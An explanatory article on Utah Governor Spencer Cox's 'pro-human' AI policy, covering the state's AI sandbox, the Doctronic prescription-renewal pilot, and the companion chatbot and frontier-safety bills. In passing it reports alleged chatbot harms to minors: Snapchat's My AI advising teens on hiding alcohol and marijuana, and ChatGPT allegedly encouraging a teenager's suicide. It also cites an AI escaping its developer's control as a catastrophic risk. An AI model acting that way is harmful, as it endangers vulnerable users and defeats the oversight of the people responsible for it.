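# Utah Governor Spencer Cox's "pro-human" stance on AI policy

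## What Cox means by "pro-human" AI

Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah since 2021, calls the state's policy on artificial intelligence "pro-human AI." Under this policy, the government largely leaves companies alone while they build AI but steps in when someone uses it to hurt people, especially children. Cox was an opponent of social media companies before he took up AI. Martin (2025), writing for Politico, pointed to Utah's lawsuit against Snapchat and its ban on phones in classrooms, and described him as preoccupied with what technology does to children's brains and to lonely adults.

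The product Cox attacks most often is the companion chatbot, which is designed to simulate a personal relationship with its user, such as a friendship or romance. He wants states to be free to restrict such products, but federal law could prevent this through preemption, which means overriding state law on the same matter. The debate also concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which only a handful of large developers build.

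### The test, and the line between development and use

Cox gave the fullest account of his policy on December 2, 2025, in a speech to technology executives, educators and policymakers at the Utah AI Summit in Salt Lake City. He said every decision about AI should start by asking whether it is "serving humankind" and "promoting human flourishing" or "making us dumber and worse". According to Deseret News, he then set two requirements. AI should be "human-guided", meaning that people stay in control of the tools that shape their work and lives, can understand them, and can hold someone accountable for them. It should also be "human-enhancing", meaning that it adds to what people can do and brings them into contact with one another. He described failure as people who "park on a couch" and let machines do everything.

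This test is broad enough that a perfectly safe product could fail it by making its users lazy. Cox does not propose that the state enforce all of it. He separates development (building and training a model) from use (offering the model to people for a purpose) to define what government should police. KPCW's *‘States must act’* (2025) reported that he told the executives government should not instruct them in how to develop AI. But once a company uses the technology to give his child a sexualized chatbot, he said, "it's my business and it's the government's business".

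He drew the same line in Washington in February 2026, in remarks that appear in Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026). This time he cited competition with China as a reason to let American companies develop their models, but said it does not excuse "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". He also predicted that the Supreme Court would back him on this, though the law on this is not settled.

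Cox's stance draws on his experience of social media. He used to visit college campuses as a self-described "true tech optimist", telling students about the Arab Spring, the uprisings of the early 2010s, and how social media would bring the world together. In the summit speech, which KSL's *Humankind reckoning* (2025) covers at length, he said the opposite had happened. He accused the companies of knowingly giving children eating disorders, anxiety and depression, and said that lawsuits were now revealing what they had known. Those are allegations, and Utah is itself suing several of the companies. Cox concludes that governments should set limits on AI early, because they let social media products spread first and are still dealing with the damage.

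Cox repeated the argument for a national audience on December 18, 2025, in a National Review article written with two members of his cabinet, Margaret Woolley Busse of the Department of Commerce and Jefferson Moss of the Governor's Office of Economic Opportunity. Utah Policy's *America needs AI that is pro-human* summarizes it. The three argued that AI could do deeper harm than social media because it can imitate a relationship and exploit a person's individual weaknesses. They also addressed readers who distrust regulation: "Guardrails do not slow innovation. Done right, they can accelerate it." As evidence, they cited Utah's own Office of AI Policy, which they said builds public trust by letting companies try out products under supervision. One young state office is weak evidence for such a general claim. The article's subheading, as it appears on the Utah Pro-Human AI Initiative's *News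 & Media* page, calls a strong national framework "essential" and gives states a role in how AI is deployed. Cox's distinction between developing AI and using it therefore also roughly divides responsibility between Washington and the states.

### Whether the position changed after 2024

Cox's policy already combined support for AI with concern about its risks in 2024, when he signed the AI Policy Act, which created the Office of AI Policy. Government Technology quoted a post on X in which he promised to support AI's growth "while taking data privacy and security threats seriously". At the office's opening that July, he talked mostly about clearing obstacles. He said new companies kept running into regulation that was "sometimes 40 or 50 years old", according to TownLift's *Utah launches ‘first-in-the-nation’ Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024). KSL's *'Trust in technology'*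 (2024) quotes him praising the new model as "government working with the innovators". In a speech at an AI Policy Summit in Sandy, Utah, before the pro-human label existed, he rejected the "heavy hand of government" but also pleaded with the technologists present to "Please be careful with your innovations", according to TechBuzz.

In his 2024 speeches, Cox mostly criticized outdated rules. By December 2025, he was focusing on companies that sold particular products to children, and he promised to fight the federal government if it tried to stop him.

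Cox's position later changed in substance. In September 2026, he asked Congress for a national framework on the development of frontier AI, including independent evaluations of the most advanced models, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. That request is hard to reconcile with telling executives that government should stay out of how they develop AI, though he had only ever opposed "heavy-handed" rules and still did not want a moratorium.

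### One model, three situations

Suppose a company trains a language model, sells it as a homework tutor, and later offers the same model to a fifteen-year-old as a sexualized companion.

Cox would leave the training alone. The state may take an interest in the tutor because it is a use, but nothing he has said points toward a ban. He would judge it by whether the student is learning or handing over the work. Busse raised that worry in an interview for FOX 13 News' *Cox announces 'pro-human' AI initiative for Utah*, where she said AI should not become a crutch in education. Guidance to schools seems a likelier response than a prohibition. Cox would have the state act against the companion immediately, even if it used the same model as the tutor and the company had trained that model far from Utah. A real strength of this distinction between training and use is that a state can police what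 companies sell to its residents without claiming authority over laboratories elsewhere.

A state could also require the developer to publish a safety plan before releasing the model, explaining how it tests for dangerous behavior and what it will do about the results. This sounds like regulation of development because it concerns how the developer builds and checks its product. But the purpose is to prevent harm to the model's users, and the state could describe the plan as a condition of sale. Cox's formula doesn't settle whether such a requirement counts as regulating development. Utah's legislature faced this question in early 2026 with H.B. 286, a bill on frontier developers.

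Legal liability raises a similar difficulty. A company pays only after its product has hurt someone, but the prospect of paying changes how it builds the product. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) cited an Institute for Family Studies survey in which more than 70% of Utah voters wanted AI companies held seriously liable if their systems badly damage infrastructure or are used to seriously harm people. The survey, which included an oversample of just over 500 people in Utah, is evidence that voters would accept duties on developers, but it doesn't show which side of Cox's line those duties belong on.

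Cox's favorite analogy, social media, makes it harder to separate the development of AI from its use. Utah Pro-Human AI Initiative's *About the Initiative* lists infinite scrolling and algorithmic curation among the faults Utah finds in social media. Companies design these features to keep people on the platform, and engineers make those choices while building the product. Similarly, if a developer trains a chatbot to keep teenagers talking for as long as possible, the harm appears in use but starts in development, and a rule against it may force the company to train the model differently. The distinction works best when a company adds a harmful purpose to an otherwise ordinary model, as with Cox's standard example, the sexualized companion.

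### What the initiative does

The Pro-Human AI Initiative, which Cox launched in the December 2025 speech, organizes the state's work under six "pillars": workforce, industry, state government, academic research, learning and education, and public protection. (In the speech he called the last one "public policy".) The state describes the initiative as an umbrella for all its AI efforts, some of which predate the name. The Office of AI Policy, for example, had already been running for more than a year.

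The clearest financial commitment is $10 million for workforce training through the Talent Ready Utah program. The money covers AI courses, applied research, and training in fields that AI depends on, such as semiconductors and energy. In their coverage of the summit, KSL wrote that the state had "allocated" the money, while Deseret News and KPCW wrote of plans to spend it, so it is safest to treat the sum as an announced commitment.

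Legal force came with an executive order that Cox signed on October 6, 2026, on the use of AI inside state agencies. KSL's *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government* (2026) sets out who must do what:

- The Department of Government Operations leads the adoption of AI across the state and sets technical safeguards against cyberattacks and "rogue AI agents".
- The Division of Technology Services works with the state's human resources division on AI training for all agency employees.
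- Other agencies look for services to the public that they could automate, keep a "human-in-the-loop" (a person who reviews the software's output) for determinations affecting individual rights, and are open about the part AI played in a decision.

The human review requirement is the most concrete example of "human-guided" in anything Cox has signed. If an agency used software to help decide whether someone keeps a professional license, a person would have to look at the case. The protection this gives depends on what counts as affecting individual rights and on whether the reviewer examines the case afresh or just approves the software's output. Executive orders in Utah "set policy for the executive branch", according to the Utah Governor's Office's *Executive Orders* page, so this one governs state employees and places no duty on a company selling chatbots.

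Most of the rest is coordination and encouragement. On February 25, 2026, the state named a nine-member task force with Busse and Moss as co-chairs. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Announces Pro-Human AI Task Force Members* (2026) lists the others, among them the Senate majority leader, the heads of the state's school and higher education systems, a machine learning researcher from Brigham Young University and the co-founder of an AI company. The task force is meant to advance the six pillars, and the state describes it as its "lead coordinating group" rather than a regulator. Cox also announced an academic consortium, a set of "moonshot" research challenges and an award for the best pro-human companies. The first three winners are due to be announced at the next summit on December 8, 2026, where, according to Utah Policy's *Pro-Human AI Summit is Dec. 8* (2026), Cox will speak alongside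 executives from Anthropic and OpenAI. Cox also wants "thousands" of AI companies instead of five, but there is no mechanism for achieving this.

### Is "pro-human" too vague?

Everyone can accept the phrase "pro-human" AI, so it may do little to settle which policies to adopt. KSL's *The pro-human pivot* asked whether it was a "marketing buzzword" or real protection for workers who fear losing their jobs. The phrase can also be used to argue for fewer laws of the kind Cox defends. Alliance for the Future's *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence* argues that a patchwork of conflicting state rules delays useful products and favors large companies that can afford the compliance costs.

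This complaint is right about "pro-human" as a legal standard. The maker of the homework tutor could not tell from the words "human-enhancing" whether its product complied. Busse told FOX 13 that the state may regulate where AI is "manipulating us" or "harming us", which is narrower but still needs definitions. In Cox's defense, he has not asked any court to apply the phrase, and Utah's binding rules cover specific conduct, such as failing to disclose that a mental health chatbot is a machine. The slogan works more like an agenda for where lawmakers and agencies should look for problems. The drawback is that a company can't learn what "pro-human" requires until the legislature writes the next bill.

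### The data center objection

A second objection concerns land and water. Utah has welcomed the very large data centers that train and run AI models, and people who live near them may reasonably ask which humans benefit. The dispute intensified over the Stratos Project, a 40,000-acre campus backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary and planned for a valley at the northern tip of the shrinking Great Salt Lake. State officials have said it could draw up to nine gigawatts of power, more than double what all of Utah now uses. Thousands of people filed formal protests against the project's requests for water rights, and those requests have since been rescinded. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah Gov. Cox issues order to protect Great Salt Lake, air quality* (2026) reports that Cox at first supported Stratos and dismissed complaints about a rushed approval as "the dumbest thing ever".

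Cox had seen part of the problem earlier. At the Sandy summit, he described a proposed data center that would need 1.4 gigawatts in a state running on about four, and said that "the math does not work". His answer then was to generate more energy. In February 2026, he said that states should support data centers without "handing out favors" to them, since the companies were rich enough to build for themselves. That position is in tension with the tax incentives Stratos receives through the Military Installation Development Authority, a quasi-governmental body that controls land use at the site.

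Cox responded to the protests with an executive order on May 29, 2026. *Establishing a Higher Bar for Data Center Development in Utah* (Cox, 2026) cites the Pro-Human AI Initiative and gives state agencies eight principles. Data centers should not increase water consumption or worsen air quality, and households should not pay for the centers' power through their bills. Agencies must also limit harm to wildlife and give the public a meaningful chance to comment. The remaining principles promote economic growth in rural Utah, more energy generation if it fits with the other principles, and leadership in pro-human AI.

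In a letter in The Salt Lake Tribune, *Utah is already answering the call on AI governance* (2026), Bennett Borden, who runs an AI company in Salt Lake City, defended the state's record. He cited the order and H.B. 76, a 2026 law that requires large data centers to report their water use, as signs that Utah is building and governing at the same time. The law does impose a duty on the companies, but the order adds less because it binds only state agencies. It mentions the development authority behind Stratos only as a body those agencies should coordinate with. Cox conceded that the order "doesn't give them additional authority", though he said it would let agencies look at other issues, such as getting water to the lake.

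The dispute also shows a problem with separating AI development from use. Training a model takes electricity, and often water, from a particular place, so development can burden people before anyone uses the product. The May order treats those burdens as matters of water, air and utility bills, and does not address the models themselves. The argument continued after the order, and a group of Utah residents called for oversight of data centers at a forum on AI that September, Harkins (2026) reported in *He lost his ghost-writing job*.

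## Utah's 2024 AI law and the Office of AI Policy

The AI Policy Act, which Cox signed on March 13, 2024, set consumer protection rules for businesses that use generative AI. It also created the Office of AI Policy, which can relax existing rules for companies that agree to test their products under state supervision.

### Three rules for businesses

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), the enrolled text of S.B. 149, defines generative AI as a system that learns from data, communicates with people through text, sound or images, and produces unscripted, human-like output with little or no human oversight. The definition covers a chatbot that runs on a language model but not a recorded phone menu.

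Utah's 2024 AI law makes businesses liable under consumer law for what their AI tells customers. If a chatbot gives a customer false information about a refund, the business is as liable as if an employee had given it. A business must also clearly tell customers who ask that they are dealing with AI and not a person. The disclosure rule is stricter for occupations that require a license or certification under the state's Department of Commerce, such as medicine. Professionals in these fields must disclose the AI even if nobody asks, either aloud at the start of a conversation or in an electronic message before a written exchange. Disclosing that a chatbot is AI does not allow a company to practice medicine through it without a license.

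The state's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a business up to $2,500 per violation or take it to court. A court can fine the business up to $2,500 per violation, order it to stop, and make it give up money it earned through the violation. A business that disobeys an order faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation.

Suppose a clinic lets an AI system conduct 100 consultations by text without telling the patients. If the division counts each consultation as one violation, the clinic could owe up to $250,000. If the division then orders the clinic to disclose its use of AI and it conducts another 20 consultations without doing so, it could owe up to $100,000 more. The division could also settle for much less.

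The legislature narrowed the third rule in 2025 with S.B. 226. Licensed professionals now have to make the unprompted disclosure only in "high-risk" interactions, which, according to National Law Review, include those involving health care data. The clinic would still have to tell its patients, but a dentist whose chatbot only gives out opening hours probably would not, unless someone asked. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the bill "extended" the 2024 law to AI in consumer transactions. That may be a fair description of the bill's reach, even though it narrowed the rule for licensed professionals.

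Lawmakers also extended the act to July 2027. H.B. 320, the 2026 bill that rewrote the office's powers, did not change that date. The act will lapse then unless the legislature extends it again, and federal law could preempt parts of it sooner.

### How a company gets a rule relaxed

The Office of AI Policy runs a research program called the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory. The office picks a subject, consults companies, academics and other agencies about it, and reports to a legislative committee each November with any laws it recommends. When the office opened in July 2024, TechBuzz News (2024) described its job as gathering experimental data on which policies work before recommending them to the legislature. The lab's first subject was AI in mental health, and that research led to Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots.

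Its most unusual power is the regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract under which the state relaxes a rule for one AI product. Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), the text of H.B. 320, sets out the procedure in force since May 6, 2026:

1. A company applies, explaining what its product does, which Utah rule stands in the way, and who would use it.
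2. It must show that it has the expertise and money to run the trial, and that the product could benefit consumers enough to outweigh the risks. It also needs a plan for monitoring those risks and a trial of suitably limited size.
3. The head of the agency responsible for the rule must sign the agreement, because the office can't relax a rule by itself. For health products this is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.
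4. The contract lists the limits on use, the safeguards, the relief from the rule, what the company must tell consumers, and what it must report. The relief may be a lower fine, time to fix a violation before any penalty, or permission to do something the rule forbids.
5. The office audits the company regularly. It can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and every law that the contract does not mention still applies.
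6. The trial can last 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions. The 2024 law allowed only one.

An agreement signed in late 2026 could therefore run until late 2029, more than two years past the act's own expiry date.

H.B. 320 also created joint interpretation agreements for companies that don't need a rule waived but can't tell whether it applies to them. For example, a rule might require a professional to "personally review" a file, and a company might make software that summarizes files for professionals. The company, the office and the relevant agency could agree on what the phrase requires, and the company could operate on that reading under the same time limits and audits. This is less drastic than suspending a rule, though a generous interpretation could have much the same effect. The office must report both kinds of agreement to the legislature.

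One smaller edit brought the law closer to Cox's distinction between development and use. Lawmakers changed one of the laboratory's purposes from encouraging the "development" of AI in Utah to encouraging its "responsible deployment".

### The first agreements

The office signed its first agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, which was developing an app that schools could offer teenagers to improve their mental wellness. In May 2025 it signed another with Dentacor to explore AI in dental care, Government Technology reported. The agreement with Doctronic drew far more attention. Doctronic, whose AI answers health questions and which also sells video visits with doctors, wanted its AI to renew prescriptions.

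Utah and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, and the prescription renewal service went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce announced it on January 6, 2026, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), describing it as the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system take part in medical decisions about renewals.

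The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it passes the patient to a doctor licensed in Utah. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

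The AI may not start a new prescription, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It can renew only drugs on an approved list, which had about 190 entries, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants and contraceptives. In return, the Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice, or parts of the telehealth rules, against this one service. Patients kept their right to sue.

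Doctors' involvement was to shrink in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterward |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of cases passed to doctors |

The office later tightened the requirements for moving from phase one to phase two. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval. This is a sensible correction, since 250 successful renewals of cholesterol pills would provide very little evidence about renewals of blood thinners.

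A bigger weakness is that the signed agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores. The office was stricter with Legion Health, which has a similar trial for psychiatric medicines. According to Utah Department of Commerce materials, Legion's targets are more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000.

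Doctronic supported its application with a study comparing its AI with board-certified clinicians across 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic produced those figures itself, and its founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote the study. The study also tested how the AI handled new complaints, which need a diagnosis, whereas renewing a heart drug requires judging whether it is still the right drug at the right dose. The 99.2% figure is therefore poor evidence that the AI can renew prescriptions safely.

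### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the program's immediate suspension "pending further discussion". The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that doctors use refills to adjust the dose and look for side effects or new interactions, and that without this check a patient may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

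Doctronic sees most prescription renewals as paperwork. In a post quoted by Medical Economics (2026), the company argued that renewing a blood pressure drug for someone who has taken it for two years without any change requires little clinical judgment, and that patients who can't get a timely refill go without their medicine. Both points are true of some patients. The trial depends on whether the AI can tell patients whose condition is stable from those who may wrongly believe nothing has changed.

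The state refused the next day. The directors of the licensing division and the AI office replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and objected that it had acted outside a public meeting, but they invited the board to examine the trial's data and comment on future proposals.

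The reply was a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger that week but a weaker one to the board's main worry, because the later phases are meant to stop having a doctor approve each renewal first. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians acknowledged that doctors were reviewing renewals in the current phase but objected to any plan for an AI to approve them without a doctor's review at the time.

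According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically lets an AI program handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration signaled that it did not plan to intervene. Utah can waive only its own rules, so the trial depends partly on the agency not intervening.

Some of the critics' points soon proved correct. On May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on whether the AI should have to see a patient's full medical record. The office conceded that missing information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's service is for. But it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and document why any declined. It argued that a strict requirement would shut out people without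 a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate, and noted that pharmacists and telehealth companies already refill prescriptions without full records.

The access argument is serious. The office's other main argument, that the approved list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most, is harder to accept. The office itself said that kidney tests were relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins, and both were on the list. In the same memo, it proposed requiring current lab results before the AI could renew certain blood thinners.

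The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, after members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns about the list. Flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, have since come off the list. The experts who reviewed the plan before launch had left both on it. The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed striking the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. Its current rules forbid companies in these trials from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

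### Results so far

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

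In May, the state released results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal 97% of the time. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to doctors, who judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

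Out of every 100 requests, the AI would approve 72. The first doctor would accept about 66 of those, and after a second opinion about two would remain that neither doctor supported on the information available. The other 28 patients would go to a doctor, about nine of them unnecessarily. The two unsupported approvals are not necessarily dangerous, since the doctors may only have wanted to ask another question. A doctor catches them in phase one before the pharmacy fills the prescription, but in phase three doctors would review only a 5–10% sample and never see most of them.

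These figures are preliminary because the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. Both 91% and 97% are below the 98% that Legion Health must exceed, although the two trials cover different drugs. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the Medical Licensing Board, the office made a more favorable comparison, reporting that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If so, a 98% target may require more agreement than two doctors would normally reach, but agreement with a doctor would also be an imprecise measure of safety.

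Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in phase one seven months after it began. It described phase two as a check of 10% of cases, whereas the signed agreement called for a review of every case. By the seven-month mark, the office had begun an independent review of the data and formed a working group with the board. Doctronic's initial term ran until October 2026, and continuing after that required a new decision from the office.

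Utah expanded the program in October 2026, adding health care as a pillar of the Pro-Human AI Initiative and bringing in outside evaluators, the Utah Department of Commerce announced. The new trials cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

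Nolla Health's acne trial goes further than Doctronic's because the AI can diagnose a condition and recommend a new treatment. It is limited to adults with milder acne and to creams and gels. The office's rules are also tighter, and it seems to have learned from the Doctronic dispute how to write a better agreement. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. The company can move to lighter review only after at least 95% agreement across hundreds of cases, with no missed warning signs. After a severe adverse event, every case returns to full review by doctors.

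### Learning before regulating

Cox and Busse (2025), in *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence*, defended this approach as a middle way, warning that "premature or overly broad regulation" can stifle a promising product. Banta (2026), in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*, described the state's approach as "learn-as-it-goes."

The design fits that view fairly well. A trial is small and temporary, the state can stop it at will, and the office must report its findings to lawmakers. In Doctronic's case, though, Utah already had a rule that reserved these decisions for licensed professionals. The state is learning whether to loosen that rule for AI, and everyone outside the trial must still follow it. This is a cautious way to deregulate, but it is less useful for deciding what new restrictions AI needs. The act's own three consumer rules did not come out of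 a trial.

A few supervised trials can reveal practical problems, such as a badly chosen drug or an unfair contract term, as Utah's already have. They can also measure how often an AI and a doctor disagree, but they are much worse at ruling out rare harms. If 250 renewals produce no serious injury, the true rate of serious injury could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of cases. After 1,250 renewals without an injury, it could still be about 1 in 400, which would be alarming in a service handling tens of thousands of renewals. The harm the board described, a patient staying too long on the wrong treatment, might not appear within a 12-month trial.

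The patients also choose to take part, and the office has acknowledged that this could skew the results. They may be unusually comfortable with technology, or they may have no doctor and so be at greater risk than average. A comparison with similar patients who renew prescriptions in the usual way would help, but the agreement doesn't require one.

The program also depends on companies having a reason to apply. Doctronic accepted monthly reports and audits because it could not legally operate as planned without the state's permission. A company selling a companion chatbot to teenagers has no such reason if no Utah rule forbids its product. The office can study these chatbots, but it has no waiver to offer their makers in exchange for data, so the legislature would have to restrict them without first testing them in a trial program.

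## Child protection, chatbots and the bill the White House opposed

Cox builds his case for state power around children because states have the most legal freedom and political support there. Courts let governments protect minors in ways they could not protect adults, and President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety. So far, Utah has used that freedom more to regulate social media than chatbots. In early 2026, its legislature considered one bill on companion chatbots and another on frontier model developers, but passed neither.

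### Social media in court

In March 2023, Cox signed two laws that required social media companies to verify users' ages, get a parent's consent before a minor opened an account, and lock minors out overnight. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued, and the legislature replaced both laws in 2024. One of the replacements, the Minor Protection in Social Media Act, required platforms to estimate users' ages and switch off autoplay, endless scrolling and push notifications for minors.

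Robert Shelby, a federal judge in Utah, blocked that act in September 2024, before it took effect. The act applied only to sites where people interact socially, so he treated it as a regulation of speech based on its content. Under the First Amendment, such a law must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Shelby found that Utah had not shown that social media causes the harms the state described, and noted that children could still find the same addictive features elsewhere online. Utah appealed, and KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (January 2026) still described the state's social media protections as on hold.

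The ruling is awkward for Cox, who uses the harms of social media to argue for regulating AI. If Utah could not prove to a judge that social media harms children, it can't defend a chatbot law by comparing chatbots to social media, and would need evidence about chatbots themselves.

Utah has also sued Meta, TikTok and Snap under its consumer protection laws. These suits are easier to defend against a free speech objection because they target how a company designed and described its product. In its 2025 suit against Snap, the state alleges that My AI, the AI chatbot built into Snapchat, gave young users dangerous advice, including how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana.

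### What Utah has enacted on chatbots and deepfakes

Utah's main chatbot law is H.B. 452, which Cox signed in 2025 after the Office of AI Policy had studied AI in mental health. It covers chatbots that hold the kind of confidential conversation people might have with a therapist. It doesn't cover a chatbot that plays a girlfriend unless the chatbot also presents itself as something like a therapist. The company must disclose that the chatbot is a machine before a user first gets access, after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell users' health information or messages, or use their messages to target advertising at them. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation.

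Cox signed H.B. 276, a bill on deepfakes (realistic synthetic images of real people), on March 24, 2026, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Ariel Defay, told a House committee that large platforms would have to get a person's consent before anyone used their tools to generate an intimate image of that person, who could withdraw consent at any time. Platforms would also have to disclose provenance data, which records how an image or video has changed, according to Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*. Lawmakers amended the bill after she spoke.

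Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, and the case may show how well such laws hold up in court. Mike Masnick (2026) of the technology site Techdirt considers the ban far too broad. A rule based on the consent of the person pictured should be easier to defend than a ban on a kind of software, because the rule protects an identifiable victim.

### The Companion Chatbot Safety Act

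H.B. 438 was the bill closest to Cox's example of a sexualized chatbot sold to a child. Its sponsor was Doug Fiefia, a Republican representative from Herriman who used to work at Google. He told the House that 72% of teenagers had tried a companion chatbot.

The version that passed the House would have required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a person, that they should take a break, and that a companion chatbot might not be suitable for them. The final Senate version, dated March 5, cut the reminders to one every three hours and dropped the warning about suitability. According to the text from the Utah Legislature, companies would also have had to:

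- stop the chatbot from encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence, and refer any user who raised these subjects to a crisis service;
- keep sexual material that is legally "harmful to minors" away from them, and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from encouraging minors to have sex, take drugs, break the law or develop an eating disorder;
- give parents tools to limit a child's time, delete the chatbot's memory of past conversations or turn it off;
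- stop selling minors' data, and get a parent's consent before targeting advertising at them.

The state could have fined a company up to $2,500 per violation, and a court could have imposed up to $50,000 for each violation of an order. If the state had counted each user as one violation, a company that failed to send the reminders to 1,000 Utah teenagers could have owed $2.5 million.

The final text had two large gaps. A company that checked ages with a state-approved method would not have been liable for breaking any of the rules specific to minors. Lawmakers presumably wanted to protect companies that were deceived about a user's age, but the exemption would also have covered a company that knew the user was 14. The bill applied only to chatbots that present themselves as "primarily useful" for companionship, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT would probably not have been covered,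 even if a teenager used it as a friend.

The House passed H.B. 438 on February 20 by a vote of 68–1. The Senate rejected it 12–15 on March 5, with two members absent, and the Utah Legislature filed it the next day with the bills that had not passed. Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, the bill's Senate sponsor at the time of the vote, had predicted in January that the Senate would probably support it. An AI-generated summary on the bill tracker run by Better Utah, an advocacy group, describes H.B. 438 as a new law, but the votes listed on the same page show that it failed.

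Utah therefore has no law written for companion chatbots, even though Cox may be the best-known governor on this issue and attacks them more than any other product. Twelve other states had one by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). They include conservative states such as Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as well as California and New York.

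### The Raine case and H.B. 286

The death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, prompted Fiefia's other bill. Raine started using ChatGPT for homework and later talked to it about his mental health. His family is suing OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, and alleges that the chatbot encouraged him to kill himself and helped him plan it, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). OpenAI has denied responsibility. On the House floor, Fiefia said the company had released the product early to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols.

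That accusation explains the design of H.B. 286. The bill would have required the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety procedures, without setting a safety standard or banning any content.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the substitute text that a House committee approved, put most of the duties on developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million that had trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, a scale only a few companies reach. Those developers would have had to do the following:

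- **Publish a public safety plan.** It would cover catastrophic risks, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The routes to such a disaster included helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, and escaping the developer's control.
- **Publish a child protection plan.** This applied to chatbots that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. The plan would address behavior that would count as intentionally or recklessly injuring a minor, or causing severe emotional distress, if a human did it.
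- **Publish risk assessments.** The developer would release summaries before offering a new model, and say how far outside evaluators had taken part.
- **Report incidents.** The Office of AI Policy would hear of a safety incident within 15 days of its discovery. If a critical incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the police or another safety agency.

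A first violation could have cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. Employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection from retaliation, with remedies including reinstatement and damages, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

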